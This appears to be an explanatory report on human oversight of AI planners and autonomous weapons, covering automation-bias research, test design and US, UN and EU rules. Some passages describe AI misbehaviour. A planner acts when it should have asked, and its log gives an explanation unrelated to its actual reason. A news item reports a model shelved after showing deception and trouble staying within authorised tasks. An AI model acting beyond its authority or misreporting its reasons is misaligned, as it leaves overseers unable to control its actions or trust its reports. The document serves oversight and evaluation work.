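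Making people think before they saw the AI's answer reduced overreliance more than explanations did in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The study tested several ways of doing this with 199 people, including asking for their own decision first and making them wait for the AI's. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an army that chooses software by asking users what they like could reject the most effective designs.

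People who make a judgment before hearing the machine's may still abandon it. Holbrook's participants all committed to a judgment before the robot spoke, and most still gave way. The first judgment therefore needs to be recorded, and a disagreement should trigger a further check, not just an invitation to reconsider. For example, the convoy's supervisor could mark the camp's edge on the latest photograph before any route appears. If the planner's route crosses the mark, the software would hold the aircraft until someone has compared the photograph with the map.

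Planting errors in training has also helped, though the evidence comes from a small study. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to manage a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it might, but they still did not check everything. There is good reason to keep planting errors after training, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one in 100 did. A supervisor who meets a bad plan once a year is looking for something even rarer. Any planted plan must be impossible to execute, in case the supervisor approves it.

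Extra time helps supervisors avoid some errors. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) found that people with longer to decide were less anchored to an AI's suggestion, and the British inquiry concluded that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. But delay is dangerous in combat, and a real missile would have reached the battery while its crew waited. Commanders can avoid much of that danger by slowing only the decisions that allow it, such as whether to strike a fixed building that has stood for years, where there is time to spend another hour checking.

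Simulations, calculations of waiting time and the military's own difficulties with several aircraft per operator all support having each person supervise fewer machines. The case is strong for supervisors who must intervene within seconds. It is weaker for those who only approve plans, because they can fail with even a single plan if they trust it too much.

Several other remedies are still proposals. A House bill introduced in July 2026 would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) adds that this duty would last for five years, and argues that control involves more than who gives final approval. The rule would force a useful second check, but at Minab an old entry typed by a person would have counted as a non-AI source,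 so the second source also needs to be recent and have a different origin. A Senate draft would have the Pentagon study how AI affects essential military skills, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports.

Summers wants allied governments to agree now which judgments stay with people, and to use AI to improve oversight as well as to speed up targeting. In British doctrine, the legal adviser already addresses whether forces could strike, and the policy adviser addresses whether they should. Palantir has since added software that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has caught some anomalies. But Cook and Smallman caution that automation that monitors other automation gives people one more system to monitor. The new software also gives staff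 more reason to assume that Maven checks for old records, as some did before it was added.

Changing who gets blamed for a needless stop is the easiest proposal to carry out, but it has the least direct evidence. A commander can still tell the supervisor before take-off that any stop made in good faith is correct, and then thank them the first time one proves unnecessary.

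## Testing the arrangement and meeting the rules on human control

Even a supervisor who feels free to press stop depends on a planner, a radio link and an onboard monitor that may never have worked together. Engineers can check each one separately, but some faults appear only in combination, as when the commander's own directive sent a stopped aircraft back to the riverbank. The commander therefore needs results from tests of the whole arrangement. If the machine carries weapons, rules also specify what people must be able to judge and stop.

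### Four measures

Testers should measure how often the planner's choice matches what the commander would have wanted in unplanned situations, how often it acts when it should have asked, how often an override succeeds within its time budget, and how often supervisors catch planted errors. A poor arrangement can do well on any one of these, so each needs a second figure alongside it:

| Measure | Cheap way to score well | Figure to report with it |
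|---|---|---|
| Choices that match the commander's | Test only easy situations | Human officers' score on the same situations |
| Actions taken without asking | Ask about everything | Needless questions per mission |
| Overrides that succeed in time | Tell the supervisor when a test is coming | The slowest times, as well as the average |
| Planted errors caught | Reject every plan | Good plans rejected |

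The measures also need combining. Suppose the planner chooses a harmful course of action in 5% of surprises, the supervisor notices 80% of those, and the override then works in time 99% of the time. The share of surprises that end in harm is

0.05 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.99) = 0.0104

or about one in 96. Raising the override's success rate to 99.9% would lower this only from 1.04% to 1.00%. A supervisor who noticed 90% of the harmful choices would lower it to 0.55%. Engineers may prefer to work on the override because it is easier to test, but in this case the supervisor's attention matters far more.

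The calculation assumes that the supervisor is equally likely to notice any harmful choice, which is not true if the supervisor and the planner use the same outdated map.

### Surprise reports for the convoy

Shattuck's experiment is a good model for testing the planner. It compared what battalion commanders expected their subordinates to do with what the subordinates would do. For the convoy, an investigator who did not help build the planner reads the order, the read-back and the authority table, then writes 40 short reports of events the order does not mention.

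The commander answers each report in writing, stating the action they would want, any other action they would accept, and whether they would want the planner to ask first. The planner receives the same reports in a simulator. Neither side sees the other's answers until both have finished.

Four of the results might look like this:

| Report | Commander's answer | Planner's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
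| A burnt-out truck blocks the north bridge, which is otherwise intact | Treat the bridge as unusable and survey the ford | The same | Match |
| The ford is too deep, and the map shows a third crossing 5 km away | Ask me before sending an aircraft there | Sends an aircraft | Acted when it should have asked |
| Cloud forces an aircraft lower, but still within the agreed band | Descend without asking | Asks the supervisor | Needless question |
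| Families are washing clothes at the ford | Survey it from higher up | The same, but its log gives better radio reception as the reason | Match by coincidence |

Shattuck found coincidences like the last one among the officers too. The investigator can detect them by writing some pairs of reports that differ in one detail. If the planner also climbs when there are no families at the ford, it was not responding to the families. This test gives better evidence than an explanation generated by the planner, which can be plausible but have little to do with how the planner made the choice.

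Two more sets of answers would make the planner's score easier to interpret. Several lieutenants should answer the same reports, because the 53% match rate in Shattuck's study came from different orders and may have little bearing on this mission. The commander should answer some reports again a week later. If the commander changes two answers out of ten, a planner that misses two out of ten may be doing about as well as anyone could.

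The investigator should list serious mismatches separately. No commander should accept a planner that matches on 39 reports but flies over the camp on the fortieth, even though it scores 97.5%.

### What 300 clean trials show

The investigator tests the override without warning the supervisor, by sending an aircraft towards the camp in a simulator or towards an empty field marked as the camp. The trial succeeds if the aircraft's measured position shows that it turned away within the 25 seconds allowed.

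Suppose 300 trials all succeed. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A higher failure rate would make it even less likely. The testers can therefore put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit *p* after *n* trials without a failure comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, this is close to 3/n, so the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the testers would need about 470 trials with only that one failure to bring it back below 1%. If they fix the fault, the repaired system is a different one, and the earlier successes count only if the repair could not have affected them.

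The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 280 of the 300 trials had a clear radio link and 20 had a jammed one, the upper limit on the failure rate under jamming would be about 14%, because it would rest on only 20 trials without a failure. Similarly, 300 trials in one afternoon with one alert supervisor are weak evidence of how a tired supervisor would perform at the end of a night shift. An enemy makes this problem worse by looking for conditions in which the override fails.

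The other measures are usually less precise because they involve fewer trials. If the planner matches the commander on 32 of the 40 surprise reports, its true match rate could be from about 65% to 90%. Planted errors provide especially few trials because they have to be rare for the test to be realistic. If one plan in 100 contains an error, the supervisor has to review 3,000 plans to see 30 errors.

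Software updates make some test results obsolete. After an update to the planner, the override trials can still count if the stop command bypasses the planner, but the tests with surprise reports need repeating, preferably with new reports that the developers haven't seen.

The commander should also decide before testing which results would ground the aircraft, because a poor score is easy to excuse once a mission depends on it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), safety chief Saachi Jain said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.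 The second problem is similar to a machine acting when it should have asked. OpenAI set the standard and judged the results itself, but it did delay a product over them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so the convoy's aircraft would not have to meet its requirements.

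The directive requires the design of any weapon it covers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper explained that the right level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. A person does not have to control the weapon by hand or approve every shot, because they can exercise judgement in deciding when, where and why to use it. This is closer to the "human command" that Hepworth and colleagues favour than to constant supervision.

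The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input from an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. Testing the software alone is not enough, because the directive's definition of failure includes jamming, human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. After a weapon's first operational tests, testers must check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. Before the weapon enters service, officials must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

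The directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials, so under the directive alone, one programme could claim "sufficient confidence" after 30 clean trials and another after 3,000. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds.

The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand. It must show which actions are theirs and which are the system's, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The Patriot crew whose missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready in April 2003 needed this kind of information. The directive sets no time limit for turning a function off, but its definition of an operator-supervised weapon implies one, since the operator must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

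A weapon must also complete each engagement within limits of time, area and other conditions that fit the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. If the link is also down, it can't get that input and must stop. The convoy's aircraft, however, may survey the ford without an answer.

The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An armed system that misreads intent could therefore cause an unintended engagement even if every component works, so testing it with surprise reports would help to show compliance.

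Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Some weapons under an operator's supervision are exempt from this review, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery defending a base would probably be exempt, despite the system's record in 2003, but it would still have to meet the testing and interface requirements. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, and the law now requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

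Software that only recommends targets to people, such as Maven, is probably not a weapon system under the directive. If it isn't, the rules would not cover the kind of failure officials described after the Minab strike, in which people approved a target based on old data.

### A revision and a new command

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The stated reasons are that AI is developing rapidly and that the armed forces should adopt systems that respect the chain of command. Another aim is to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

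A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rushed update could weaken testing and reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Gallego was concerned about friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might restrict US access to its bases. An enemy would therefore have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego also asked what would prevent recommendations from decision-support software from leading to friendly fire.

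Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need only an update. Even a small change could exempt a weapon from the senior review by moving it from "autonomous" to "semi-autonomous".

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public one. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but that notice need not be public.

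The Pentagon is also reorganising the forces that would use these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command.

The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander for its Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing authority if Congress does not act. In early December 2026, the command therefore had an approved mission but was not yet a working headquarters.

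The plan complicates the directive's division of labour. The military services and Special Operations Command now develop and test weapons, while combatant commanders must use them in ways consistent with that testing. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" to speed up adoption. It could then be judging tests of weapons it is under pressure to field, so a revised directive should make clear who checks its results.

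### Buying software that people can override

A commander can override a system only if its buyer asked for that feature. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether US guidance on buying software would lead a programme office to ask for an override. They took two hypothetical programmes through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. One was a conventional flight-planning optimiser that produces fuel-efficient routes for people to review. The other was an AI targeting aid that combines images, radar and signals intelligence and recommends targets to a human operator.

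For each programme, they asked whether the guidance gave staff enough direction on five concerns. The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner. For the targeting aid, they rated it "explicit" on testing but "partial" on data, cybersecurity and traceability, maintenance over time, and human oversight.

The Pentagon has many principles on human oversight, including that people should be able to disengage a system that misbehaves. But Lugo and Davis found that the software pathway does not require a programme to document how it meets these principles or to pass a review on them. A programme can move from planning to execution without a fixed step to check that people will be able to oversee the system. A programme office could therefore follow the process and still buy a targeting aid with no documented limits on its use and no explicit means of overriding it. Lugo and Davis recommend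 a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with required content on oversight.

The ratings are one analyst's judgements about guidance for invented programmes, so they don't show how often real programmes leave out an override. The study's list of main documents also omits Directive 3000.09, which requires clear procedures for turning off a weapon's functions. That requirement may narrow the gap when a targeting aid is part of a weapon, but not when an office buys it as separate software.

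The type of software matters because it changes what the supervisor has to do. The convoy's planner estimates what a commander wants, so its supervisor has to recognise when the estimate is wrong, which is much closer to the job of someone using the targeting aid. The flight-planning optimiser applies fixed logic to known data such as fuel and weather, so a reviewer can check whether it calculated correctly. A programme office might treat the two planning tools alike because the convoy's planner also produces routes.

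### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts certain weapons. In 2023, they asked a group of experts to draft by consensus elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the "judgment" of US policy with the "control" that many other governments and campaigners want. The phrase doesn't specify how much of either a situation requires.

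Support for negotiating on the basis of this draft grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states supported a binding treaty by the middle of the convention's review conference in November 2026. Jurist, a legal news service, describes these states more cautiously as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one.

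Most governments at the conference argued that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act would leave civilians exposed to rapidly advancing technology. *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement the International Committee of the Red Cross made during the conference, urged governments to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

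The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

Russia's legal argument is partly right, because the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. But the law does not specify how much a commander must know about an autonomous weapon's likely behaviour, or whether anyone must be able to stop it. A new agreement could add those details. Even a strong treaty might not cover a strike like the one on Minab, because the UN's description of autonomous weapons covers only systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

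The convention works by consensus, so a majority of its 128 parties could not overcome the objections. The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that the expert group will instead draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will then decide whether to make it binding.

Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the compromise for delaying prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people. The new mandate goes further than the one from 2023, because the group will now draft an instrument instead of elements for one, but it leaves the main disagreement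 unresolved for at least two more years.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has passed binding rules on overriding AI, but only for civilian systems. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

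Article 14 is more explicit than Directive 3000.09 about safe states and automation bias, but neither sets a time limit for stopping the system. Developers would still need a time budget to show that oversight is effective.

The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU lawmakers reasoned that international law was better suited to regulating military AI, which leaves the matter largely to talks such as those in Geneva. Whether the Act covers a piece of software can therefore depend on who uses it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes dispatching emergency medical services, so the convoy's planner might need a stop function if a European ambulance service used it, but not if an army did.

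Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Until then, Article 14 does not require the ambulance service's supplier to provide a stop function either.
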